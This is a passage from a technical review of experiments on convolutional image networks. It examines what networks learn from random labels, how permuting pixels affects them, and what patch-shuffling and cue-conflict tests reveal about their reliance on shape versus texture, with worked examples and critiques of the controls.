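The eigenvectors point along (1, 1), where both pixels get brighter together, and (1, −1), where one gets brighter and the other darker. The variances along them are 1.8 and 0.2. If the patches follow a Gaussian distribution, swapping the two pixels or reversing both signs leaves that distribution unchanged.

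If one training run produces the filter (0.9, 0.5), runs that produce (0.5, 0.9), (−0.9, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.9) are equally probable. The mean of these four filters is zero. Each weight has variance (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, and the covariance between the two weights is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so

Σ_w = [ 0.53  0.45 ; 0.45  0.53 ].

Its eigenvectors again point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances 0.98 and 0.08. Any other starting filter would have given the same two directions. None of the four filters is an eigenvector, and Maennel and colleagues likewise note that one can't see the alignment in individual filters from real networks.

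True labels can break the symmetry. For example, if the class depends on whether the left pixel is bright, swapping the pixels gives images that no longer match their labels. The filters may then put more weight on the left pixel, which rotates the eigenvectors of Σ_w.

The proof assumes that patches are Gaussian, independent and non-overlapping, which isn't true of photographs. Maennel and colleagues therefore measured alignment in a small convolutional network with 256 filters, trained on CIFAR10. Throughout training, the filters were far better aligned with the eigenvectors of the patches than with a random set of perpendicular directions, whether the labels were random or true. They suggest that true labels make little difference here because a patch of three by three pixels reveals almost nothing about the class.

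However, alignment alone doesn't show that the network has learned anything, because it is already perfect before training. The weights then vary equally in all directions, so every direction is an eigenvector of Σ_w. Training changes how much the filters vary along each eigenvector, which the symmetry argument doesn't predict. In the experiments, the filters typically varied more along directions in which the patches varied more, but less again along the directions of greatest patch variance. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without proof, that the network learns high-variance patterns faster, but that the most prominent ones would dominate the rest if training did not compensate.

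*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) extends the comparison beyond the first layer by separating the spatial patterns in the filters from the way each layer combines its input channels. The same spatial patterns emerge with true and random labels. In VGG-type networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, the channel combinations differ between true and random labels but not between different sets of random labels.

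The last result seems to conflict with *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019), which concludes that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) likewise reports that the deep layers of generalizing networks resemble each other more than those of memorizing networks do. The last result and these findings could both be right, since networks whose weights have similar covariances can still respond differently to the same image.

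### When pretraining on random labels helps

Maennel and colleagues also tested whether learning from random labels helps a network with a later task. They trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with five random classes, and then on 25,000 other images. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can speed up later learning by itself, so they scaled each layer's weights back to their original size before the second stage. The pretrained network fitted the new images faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. With true labels, however, it ended with lower test accuracy than the network trained from scratch.

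To find out what had carried over, the researchers used a smaller network with one convolutional layer. They replaced its pretrained filters with new ones drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Averaged over 12 runs, the training curve with the new filters was almost the same as with the pretrained ones. The covariance therefore accounts for nearly all the benefit of the pretrained filters in this network.

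They also produced a head start without random labels. They computed the eigenvectors of the patches directly from the images, chose plausible variances for the filters, and repeated the procedure on each layer's outputs to set the next layer. After 100 training steps with true labels, test accuracy was 31% with ordinary starting weights and 40% with three convolutional layers set in this way. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 53% and 56%. This is good evidence that the head start comes from the images, since no labels were used to set the filters.

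*Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) proves convergence for a procedure that trains first on a small set with random labels and then on real labels.

Pretraining can also slow the second stage. VGG16 learned more slowly after pretraining with 50 random classes instead of five, but the researchers also changed the initial scale of the weights and the length of pretraining, so the number of classes may not be the cause. Many units in the later layers stopped responding to almost any image as soon as the second stage began. A unit that outputs zero for every training image receives no gradient through its own output and may never recover. In small networks, widening the last hidden layer from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the slowdown, as one would expect if the network was short of active units.

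Across more than 3,000 trained networks, pretraining often sped up the second stage and rarely slowed it. But in one set of ImageNet experiments, when the second stage used 50,000 images, pretraining helped only ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. ResNet18 was also the only architecture whose weights the researchers had not scaled back, so larger weights may explain the result.

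### Reading colour and texture from a flawed network

Graziani and colleagues asked which visual properties can be recovered from a network that has memorized its labels. They trained Inception V3 on 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 categories, once with true labels and once with every label random. They then used linear readouts from an early layer to predict 17 properties of each image, such as the share of blue pixels or the contrast between neighbouring pixels.

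For nine properties, including blue, green and black, the readouts did about equally well on both networks. For seven, including orange, red and contrast, they did markedly worse on the random-label network. The last property, the share of white pixels, was easy to read from both networks after only 50 passes through the data. The random-label network therefore contained a good deal of information about colour and texture.

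It is less clear that training put this colour information in the network. On held-out images, the readouts of the random-label network had mean squared errors of 0.032 for cyan and 0.29 for orange. For an untrained network, the paper reports errors of 200,000 and 700,000. The share of cyan pixels lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. Even if the researchers rescaled the values, errors this large suggest that the regression failed numerically, perhaps because the activations had an unsuitable scale. They are weak evidence about whether an untrained network contains colour information, and a first layer of random filters would probably preserve much of it.

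A second experiment shows a clearer effect of depth. Graziani and colleagues trained perceptrons with six hidden layers on MNIST, with anywhere from none to all of the labels randomized. A readout could recover the area of a digit from the first layer equally well no matter how many labels were random. From deeper layers, it recovered the area less accurately as more labels were randomized.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds a related difference in the weights of several architectures, including a VGG network. The inner layers have low rank under true labels, meaning they pass on only a few combinations of their inputs. Their rank is much higher under random labels, perhaps because the network must then preserve the details that distinguish one image from another.

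### Random labels with augmentation

All of Maennel's networks were trained without data augmentation, because augmentation is a weak form of supervision. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* shows how strong this supervision can be. The researchers trained ResNet18 on random labels while randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the images and blending pairs of them. Every altered version of a photograph kept the original's random label, and blended images got blended labels.

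They then froze the network and classified each test image by a vote among the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features. The table gives the accuracy as a percentage. CIFAR100 has 100 classes and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Training of ResNet18 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
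| True labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

Without augmentation, training on random labels left the features less useful than those of an untrained network. The damage was mostly in the later layers. In the earliest layer measured on CIFAR10, accuracy fell only from 36.9% to 34.3%. A linear readout of the final features recovered some class information that the vote among neighbours missed, with 29.8% accuracy after training on random labels, against 43.8% for the untrained network. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) also finds that features learned from random labels can be less informative than random features.

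With augmentation, the network still fitted all the random labels of the unaltered training images, but its features came close to those learned from true labels. Training took far longer. Neither the training loss nor the readout improved for about 3,000 passes through CIFAR10, and then both improved rapidly.

Augmentation seems to help because the network sees versions of the same photograph, which share much more than their class. To test whether adding more images of the same true class under each random label would be enough, the researchers took 1,000 CIFAR10 photographs and replaced the augmented versions of each with 50 other photographs of its class. The vote among neighbours reached only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 photographs.

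The researchers think that augmentation gives the network too many images to memorize separately. When they gave each altered version of a photograph its own random label, the network had more trouble fitting the labels as the number of versions grew, and eventually could not fit them in the allotted training time. If all versions share a label, the network can learn to give them similar features and then memorize one label per photograph.

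The squared error used in these experiments directly rewards giving the same output for different versions of a photograph. Suppose the target is 1 and the network outputs 0.8 and 0.4 for two versions. The mean squared error is (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.20, which is the sum of the variance of the two outputs, 0.04, and the squared distance of their mean from the target, (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The network can reduce the variance by making the two outputs agree, whatever the label is.

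Measurements of the features fit this account. The researchers divided the distance between the features of two versions of a photograph by the distance between the features of different photographs. The average ratio was 0.87 before training and 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation. With augmentation, it was 0.68 for random labels and 0.69 for true labels. The network memorized the random labels mainly in two additional layers after the convolutional part. A readout could recover the random labels from those layers, but hardly at all from earlier ones.

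### Choosing a null condition

On CIFAR10, the measured benefit of true labels depends on the baseline and on augmentation. Training on true labels without augmentation gives a readout accuracy of 83.6%. This is 71 points above the random-label network but only 43 points above the untrained one, because memorizing random labels destroyed class information that the untrained network had preserved. When both networks are trained with augmentation, the gap between true and random labels shrinks to 15 points. An experiment to measure what labels contribute should therefore report the augmentation and include an untrained network as a second baseline.

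If a feature appears under both true and random labels, the labels don't explain it, though the network may still have learned it from the images. Comparing it with an untrained network of the same architecture helps to show whether it did. If the untrained network also has the feature, the architecture and starting weights are enough to produce it. If not, training on images probably produced it, as with the uneven variances of the first-layer filters.

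A feature that appears only under true labels needs the same check, since training on random labels may have removed it. Replacing the photographs with independent noise gives another null condition. If every pixel has mean zero and the same variance, the covariance matrix of the patches is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the images have no preferred patterns for the filters to pick up.

Tests for memorization also need a comparison with networks trained on true labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a vision transformer (a non-convolutional network) trained only on the true labels of ImageNet. The researchers also gave each training image a random label, and a single layer attached to the network learned to predict about 70% of these labels. The same layer failed on frozen, untrained features. A layer that can predict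 random labels for the training images therefore doesn't show that the network was trained on random labels.

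## Training on images with permuted pixels

Zhang and colleagues found that a convolutional network can fit photographs after a fixed permutation of their pixels, but they did not report how well it classified new ones. Ivan (2019) measured this in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* by applying the same random permutation to every training and test image, keeping each pixel's three colour values together.

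The convolutional network was a smaller version of VGG16 with three-by-three filters. As a control, Ivan trained a network with the same fully connected layers but no convolutional layers, so each first-layer unit had a separate weight for every pixel. The settings were the same for natural and permuted images.

### Why the permutation does not affect the control

In this example, a two-by-two image has 4 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row. A first-layer unit of a fully connected network has weights 1 and −2 for the top row and 0 and 1 for the bottom row, so it computes 4 − 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. If we swap the top right and bottom left pixels of every image, this image's rows become 4, 2 and 1, 3, and the old weights give 4 − 4 + 0 + 3 = 3. If we also swap the two corresponding weights, the unit computes 4 + 0 − 2 + 3 = 5 again.

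Every fully connected network therefore has a counterpart that gives the same outputs on the permuted images. Training is equally likely to find either one. The starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, so the permuted set is as probable as the original. The gradient for each weight is its pixel's value times a number shared by all the unit's weights, so permuting the pixels permutes the updates in the same way. Ivan used the optimiser Adam, which scales each weight's step by that weight's own past gradients, and this preserves the symmetry. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove the general result, which they call permutation equivariance, in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* It guarantees the same distribution of predictions, but two training runs can still differ.

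Convolution lacks this symmetry. Suppose a filter covers two horizontally adjacent pixels with weights u and v. On a 2×2 image with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it outputs ua + vb and uc + vd. Swapping b and c puts a directly above b, where the filter never covers both, so no choice of weights can restore ua + vb.

Weight sharing can prevent the filters from compensating for a permutation even when the related pixels stay together. If we swap only a and b, the filter needs the weights v, u in the top row and u, v in the bottom row to give the same outputs as before. A convolution uses the same weights in both rows, so this works only if u = v. Changing the filters can compensate for some permutations (mirroring every filter compensates for mirroring every image), but almost never for a random permutation of 1,024 pixels.

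### Accuracy on three collections

The table gives the peak test accuracy in per cent. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Network and images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, natural | 99.5 | 94.3 | 88.9 |
| Convolutional, permuted | 98.2 | 89.6 | 57.3 |
| Fully connected, natural | 98.7 | 91.0 | 59.3 |
| Fully connected, permuted | 98.6 | 90.9 | 59.3 |

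The control behaves as the symmetry argument predicts. The convolutional network loses 31.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR10 and only 1.3 on MNIST, but its error rate grows by a similar factor on both datasets, 3.8 on CIFAR10 and 3.6 on MNIST, where it rises from 0.5% to 1.8%.

On permuted images, the convolutional network performed worse than the control throughout training on all three collections. Its convolutional layers therefore seem to hurt performance slightly when adjacent pixels are unrelated. Ivan found the same effect in repeated runs but doesn't report how much the results varied between them.

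### Partial permutations

Ivan also varied the strength of the permutation on CIFAR10 and plotted the results as curves. One version cuts the images into square patches and applies a fixed permutation to the patches. Accuracy falls as the patches get smaller, and it is already considerably lower with 16 patches of eight by eight pixels. Patches this large preserve most of the local structure, since 28 of the 31 pairs of adjacent pixels in each 32-pixel row lie within a patch. The drop in accuracy must therefore come mainly from the rearrangement of larger parts or from the false edges where patches meet.

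Another version goes through the image row by row and swaps each pixel with a random one within a distance D. A pixel can be swapped several times and so move further than D, though Ivan considers this effect small. Accuracy falls quickly as D grows, until it matches the accuracy under the full permutation.

Training on a single colour channel lowers accuracy by about two points on natural images but by considerably more on permuted ones. The permutation preserves colour because it keeps the three values of each pixel together. Without local shapes, the network apparently relies more on colour.

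A similar experiment on a vision transformer shows that a partial permutation can be misleading. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) swapped pairs of pixels anywhere in the 224-by-224 images of ImageNet, using the same swaps for every image. The transformer divides its input into groups of 256 pixels, normally 16-by-16 patches.

| Pairs swapped | Share of all pairs (%) | Accuracy (%) |
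|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 82.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 82.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 81.9 |
| 10,000 | 39.9 | 80.5 |
| 20,000 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| 25,000 | 99.6 | 57.6 |

The first 20,000 swaps reduced performance by 5.3 points, and the last 5,000 reduced it by 19.9. If no pixel moves twice, 20,000 swaps leave about 10,000 pixels in place, as many as in a 100-by-100 picture. Those pixels are probably enough to recognise most objects, so a small drop under a partial permutation is weak evidence that spatial structure doesn't matter.

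### Dilated convolutions

A dilated filter leaves gaps between the pixels it covers. Ivan used four-by-four filters with a dilation rate of 4. Each filter takes every fourth pixel in each direction, so its 16 pixels span a 13-by-13 square. Without padding, the first such layer shrinks a 32-by-32 image to 20 by 20 and the second shrinks it to 8 by 8, so a third would not fit.

Replacing the entire convolutional stack with two of these layers raised accuracy on permuted CIFAR10 from 57.3% to 62%, slightly above the control. A single layer of eight-by-eight filters did not exceed 60%, and fully connected networks with more layers did not exceed 62%.

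Ivan says that the permutation turns local correlations into long-range ones, which wider filters are more likely to capture. This doesn't seem right for a fully random permutation. Former neighbours can end up anywhere, so 16 spaced-out pixels are no more likely to include former neighbours than 16 pixels in a compact square. The same is true after two layers, where a unit depends on 49 pixels with either kind of filter. The dilated network also had far fewer layers than the VGG-type network, which may be what helped. Two layers of ordinary four-by-four filters would have been a better comparison.

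### Similar confusions

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier assigns images of each class to each of the possible classes. On CIFAR10, the convolutional network's matrices for natural and permuted images look alike. In both, ships and automobiles are the easiest classes, and the network confuses cats and dogs most often. For each class, Ivan correlated the network's predictions on natural images with those on permuted images. The mean correlation was 0.870, ranging from 0.645 for deer to 0.982 for dogs.

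These correlations are weak evidence of whether the networks make the same mistakes, because they include the correct predictions. Suppose one network gets 90% of cats right and calls the other 10% dogs, while another gets 57% right and spreads its errors evenly over the eight classes other than cat and dog. The two have no errors in common, but their predictions still have a correlation of about 0.98. Leaving out the correct predictions would make the comparison much more informative.

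The control shows how much of the difference could be chance. By the symmetry argument, training the control on natural and on permuted images amounts to running the same experiment twice. Yet its mean correlation was 0.947, not 1, and its accuracy on birds differed by 6.9 points between the two runs. The convolutional network's mean correlation was lower, at 0.870, so the permutation probably changes which classes that network confuses, at least somewhat.

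### The right baseline

The convolutional network's accuracy of 57.3% on CIFAR10, where guessing gives 10%, need not mean that it still finds much spatial structure. The control gets 59.3% without any built-in assumption about which pixels are neighbours. If ship photographs tend to be blue near the bottom, the pixels from that region are still blue after a fixed permutation, and a network can learn where they went.

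*How far can we go without convolution* (2015) reached 69.62% on CIFAR10 with a deeper fully connected network that used pretraining and dropout. Its training did not depend on the order of the pixels, so even 59.3% underestimates the accuracy possible without knowing the layout.

A fixed permutation destroys no information about the classes, so these accuracies do not measure how much is left. In *Kaleidoscope*, Dao, Sohoni and colleagues (2020) trained a network to undo such a permutation. Without using labels, they first adjusted a matrix that can represent any permutation until adjacent pixels in the rearranged images had similar values. A ResNet18 trained on top of this matrix reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 73.7% without the unscrambling step and 94.9% on the original images. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) also trained networks to reconstruct permuted images. Models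 that learned only how to combine channels, not positions, did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

When the same permutation is applied to every image, accuracy shows how much class information a particular learner can extract without the local structure it was built to use.

### Other networks and larger images

Ivan's study covers small images and one family of convolutional networks, and some of its details do not carry over to others. Dao and colleagues found that their convolutional network outperformed the fully connected one on permuted CIFAR10, 73.7% to 61.2%, whereas Ivan's did slightly worse than the fully connected one.

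One possible reason is that Dao and colleagues did not use a random permutation. They wrote each row and column number in binary and reversed its digits, so that row 1 (00001) moved to place 16 (10000) and row 2 (00010) to place 8 (01000). This separates neighbours in a regular way, so that rows 0 and 1 end up 16 places apart, as do rows 2 and 3. A filter that applies the same weights everywhere can exploit such regularities. The researchers also tuned the training settings for their networks.

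Sharing weights can also help when the permutation is random. Li and colleagues describe a task where each image has a single non-zero pixel, either +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights for a pixel get no gradient while that pixel is zero. If the non-zero pixel appears in only half of the positions during training, the network does no better than chance when it appears in the other half. A convolution with one shared weight, followed by a sum over positions, can learn the rule from a single image, whether or not the pixels are permuted. In photographs, overall colour may give convolutional networks a similar advantage.

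The large drop also occurs with larger images and more data. In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) trained networks on about 300 million photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, then fitted a linear readout to five labelled images per ImageNet class. When they permuted all the pixels, the convolutional ResNet50 lost about 75% of its accuracy, apparently in relative terms. Mixer, a network that applies the same weights to every patch and then combines information across patches, lost about 45%. When they permuted the patches and applied one shared permutation to the pixels within each patch, Mixer's accuracy did not change, because reordering its weights compensates for both steps, but ResNet50's accuracy still fell a good deal.

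Ivan used no data augmentation. This probably lowered the accuracy on natural images, but it kept the control valid. Shifting or flipping a photograph before permuting it reveals which pixels were neighbours, so the symmetry argument no longer holds. A fully connected network in *How far can we go without convolution* reached 78.62% accuracy with flips, rotations and shifts, about nine points more than the best one without them.

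### What the drop measures

The drop from 88.9% to 57.3% measures what the convolutional architecture gains when the arrangement of pixels matches its filters. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, give one precise account of such a match. They divide the input features into a contiguous block and the rest, and measure the dependence between the two groups by their entanglement, a quantity from quantum physics. The numbers that describe the data form a matrix, with one group along the rows and the other along the columns. If ρ₁, ρ₂, … are its squared singular values, scaled to add up to 1, the entanglement is

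−Σᵢ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ.

The entanglement is 0 if the matrix is a single column pattern times a single row pattern, and ln 2, about 0.69, if two equally strong pairs of patterns are needed to form the matrix. Alexander and colleagues prove that a certain locally connected network can predict accurately if and only if the entanglement is low for every block produced by repeatedly halving the input. A random permutation scatters related pixels over different blocks, which should raise the entanglement. The theorem does not cover networks like VGG16, but in experiments with common convolutional networks, accuracy was also lower where entanglement was higher.

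The loss of locality does not explain the whole drop. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers that treat every pixel as a separate input and learn from scratch what each position means. These networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, yet on CIFAR-100 a small one reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the same transformer with two-by-two patches. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that permuting pixels is so destructive in ordinary architectures because it also disrupts weight sharing, as in the example where only a and b changed places. This explanation fits the algebra of convolution well.

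Ivan's result is a "needed" finding, because a network trained without the natural arrangement of pixels does worse. The network that scores 57.3% learned its own weights from permuted images, so its low accuracy does not show which features the 88.9% network contains, or how much that network's predictions depend on the arrangement of an object's parts.

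## Shuffling patches of the test image

Shuffling patches of only the test images can show whether a network trained on ordinary photographs depends on the arrangement of an object's parts. The experimenter cuts each test image into a square grid, puts the pieces back in random order, and measures how often the network still gives the right class.

On ImageNet's usual 224-by-224 images, a 3×3 grid gives nine pieces about 75 pixels wide, and a 6×6 grid gives 36 about 37 pixels wide. Pixels within a piece keep their neighbours, so an eye or a patch of fur can survive a shuffle that destroys the dog's outline. The network never trains on shuffled images, so it can't learn to undo a permutation, and it hardly matters whether all images share one permutation or each gets a new one.

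If accuracy drops, the network used something that the shuffle destroyed. Researchers disagree about what that was.

### Networks with small windows

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that cannot use the arrangement of parts. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with one-by-one filters in place of most three-by-three filters, which limits the receptive field of the last convolutional layer to a window 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes the evidence for each class from each window separately and then averages over all windows, which discards their positions as global average pooling does.

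With 33-pixel windows, the BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel windows, its top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Small windows therefore contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, but an ordinary network might also use larger structures.

Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of the same strategy in ordinary networks by scrambling photographs with a texture synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with nearly the same Gram matrices as the original. A Gram matrix contains the product of every pair of feature maps in a layer, averaged over all positions, so it records which features occur together but not where. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, though people found many of them hard to recognise. The test favours VGG-16, because Brendel and Bethge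 chose an algorithm that nearly preserves this network's local features. They note that the algorithm doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so the result may not extend to these deeper networks.

They also masked small squares of an image, one at a time and all together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking well-separated squares add up. If masking a beak removes 3 points of evidence and masking a leg removes 2, masking both removes 5. A network that recognises the bird only by beak and leg together might lose 4 points from masking either one, and no more than 4 from masking both. In VGG-16, the effects of masking squares more than 30 pixels apart also nearly added up. They added up less closely in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks combine distant parts to some extent.

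Even a BagNet would not be immune to patch shuffling. It ignores where its windows lie, but a cut damages every window that it passes through. A piece of width w has room for w − q + 1 positions of a q-pixel window in each direction. On a g×g grid, the share of all windows that lie within a single piece is therefore

((224 − g(q − 1)) / (225 − q))².

The table gives this share in per cent.

| Grid | Piece width (pixels) | 9-pixel windows | 17-pixel windows | 33-pixel windows |
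|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 112 | 93 | 85 | 69 |
| 3×3 | 75 | 86 | 72 | 44 |
| 4×4 | 56 | 79 | 59 | 25 |
| 6×6 | 37 | 66 | 38 | 3 |
| 8×8 | 28 | 55 | 21 | 0 |

A 6×6 grid leaves only 3% of the 33-pixel windows intact, so accuracy could collapse at this grid size even in a network whose output doesn't depend on how its windows are arranged.

### One object's shape with another's texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks follow shape or texture when the two indicate different classes. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, all from 16 categories such as cat, elephant and bottle, and used a style transfer algorithm to repaint the objects with the textures. One resulting image showed a cat with elephant skin. They used only source images that all four of their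 networks classified correctly, because otherwise a network might fail to follow a cue simply because it could not recognise it.

They showed 1,280 of these cue-conflict images to the networks and to ten people. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The networks had also done much worse than people on plain silhouettes and line drawings, but Geirhos and colleagues didn't want to rely on that result because the networks had never trained on such images.

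They attribute the preference to the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and named the result Stylized-ImageNet. Training ResNet-50 on these images raised its shape score from 22% to 81%. Small windows were also much less useful on the repainted images. A BagNet with 9-pixel windows reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50's accuracy fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. So the architecture can learn to use larger structures if the textures are uninformative.

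One of several faults in the cue-conflict images is that style transfer also paints the texture over the white background, so the texture covers more of the image than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version without texture in the background. Removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had raised them on the standard test. Because changing only the background has such a large effect, it is hard to read the score as a measure of how well a network represents shape.

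Many of the images are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people identified the shape category of 78% of the cue-conflict images but the texture category of only 42%. When convolutional networks could choose among all of ImageNet's classes, their answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The shape score does not reflect these failures because it is a ratio. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

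### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force a choice between conflicting shape and texture. A network may classify by texture in these tests because the texture is conspicuous, even if it relies more on shape to classify ordinary photographs. They therefore remove one feature at a time from such photographs and measure how much accuracy falls.

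They use two transformations for each of three features: shape, texture and colour. To disrupt shape, they shuffle patches of the image or rotate each patch in place. To reduce texture, they apply a Gaussian blur or a bilateral filter, which preserves strong edges better than the blur does because it mainly averages pixels of similar colour. To disrupt colour, they convert the image to greyscale or shuffle its colour channels.

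The researchers tested whether the shape and texture transformations worked as intended by applying them to 800 ImageNet photographs. Their texture score combines the variance of brightness within small windows with the share of the image's energy in high spatial frequencies, which represent fine detail. Their shape score compares the edges and brightness gradients of the original and transformed images. A score of 1 means no loss.

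| Transformation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffle, 6×6 | 1.000 | 0.176 |
| Patch rotation, 6×6 | 1.000 | 0.293 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |

The almost ideal scores for patch shuffling are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers counted any texture measure above 1 as exactly 1. The table therefore can't show whether the cuts added contrast and fine detail, though an average of 1.000 over 800 photographs suggests that the cuts did so in nearly all of them.

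The shape score has a different problem. It compares the two images position by position, so it can fall when an edge only moves. For example, the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has successive differences of 0, 1, 0, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the differences become 0, 0, 1, 0, and the correlation between the two sets is −1/3. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) moved a whole photograph sideways by five pixels. Their shape measures dropped sharply, though the object was as recognisable as before. The score of 0.176 therefore shows that edges are no longer where they were, but it doesn't measure how much shape is left inside the pieces.

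### People and networks on the same images

For their main comparison, Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories, 800 in total. Twenty people each viewed every photograph once, in one of five versions: original, shuffled on a 3×3 grid, shuffled on a 6×6 grid, filtered to reduce texture, or greyscale. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by an image of noise. Participants then chose from an alphabetical list of category names or clicked "not clear". Geirhos and colleagues had used icons instead, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that these steered people towards shape.

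The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and networks kept. The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture, but one was trained with a basic recipe and the other with a modern one that uses more augmentation and more passes through the data. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer that was trained on pairs of images and captions.

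| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, standard | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet50 keeps most of its accuracy when the patches are 75 pixels wide but loses most of it at 37 pixels. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, the contours of parts rather than the outline of the whole object. They also conclude that the architecture doesn't determine this reliance, since better training raised the same network's score from 28% to 62%.

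However, whether shape or texture matters more depends on the grid. Reducing texture lowered the standard ResNet50's performance slightly more than the 3×3 shuffle did, but far less than the 6×6 shuffle did. The conclusion that shape matters more than texture therefore applies specifically to 37-pixel pieces and the particular filter used to reduce texture.

Further experiments suggest that the method can detect reliance on texture where one would expect it. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture, but zebra, spider's web, stone wall and guacamole were among those that depended unusually little on local shape. The texture filter impaired networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs, where fields and residential areas look like patterns, much more than networks for ordinary photographs. Several networks for medical images depended heavily on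 colour.

### Cuts, thresholds and the choice of photographs

Shuffling moves the parts of an object, but it also cuts contours, creates straight edges where unrelated pieces meet, and mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background. The result looks unlike anything in the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone.

To control for the false edges, Burgert and colleagues shuffled an image, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the cuts, and laid them over the unshuffled original. The object stays in one piece but has grid lines across it. The table compares relative accuracy, in per cent, with the lines alone and with full shuffling.

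| Network | Grid | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 2×2 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| | 4×4 | 80.9 | 54.8 |
| | 8×8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet50, modern | 2×2 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| | 4×4 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| | 8×8 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2×2 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| | 4×4 | 95.7 | 85.9 |
| | 8×8 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

They conclude that the grid lines alone don't explain the drop. This is clearly right for ConvNeXtV2, which lost 9 points from the 8×8 lines and 65 from shuffling. For ResNet50, the lines could explain much of the drop. On the 8×8 grid, the standard version lost 46 points from the lines, half as many as from shuffling. On the 4×4 grid, the modern version lost only three points more from shuffling than from the lines.

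The lines also interrupt the object's contours, as Burgert and colleagues note, so part of the lines' effect may be a loss of shape. Subtracting the effect of the lines therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rearrangement. The researchers also report no control for the 3×3 and 6×6 grids, the two sizes used in the comparison with people. Judging by the neighbouring sizes, lines alone would probably lower the standard ResNet50's score by 19 to 46 points on a 6×6 grid.

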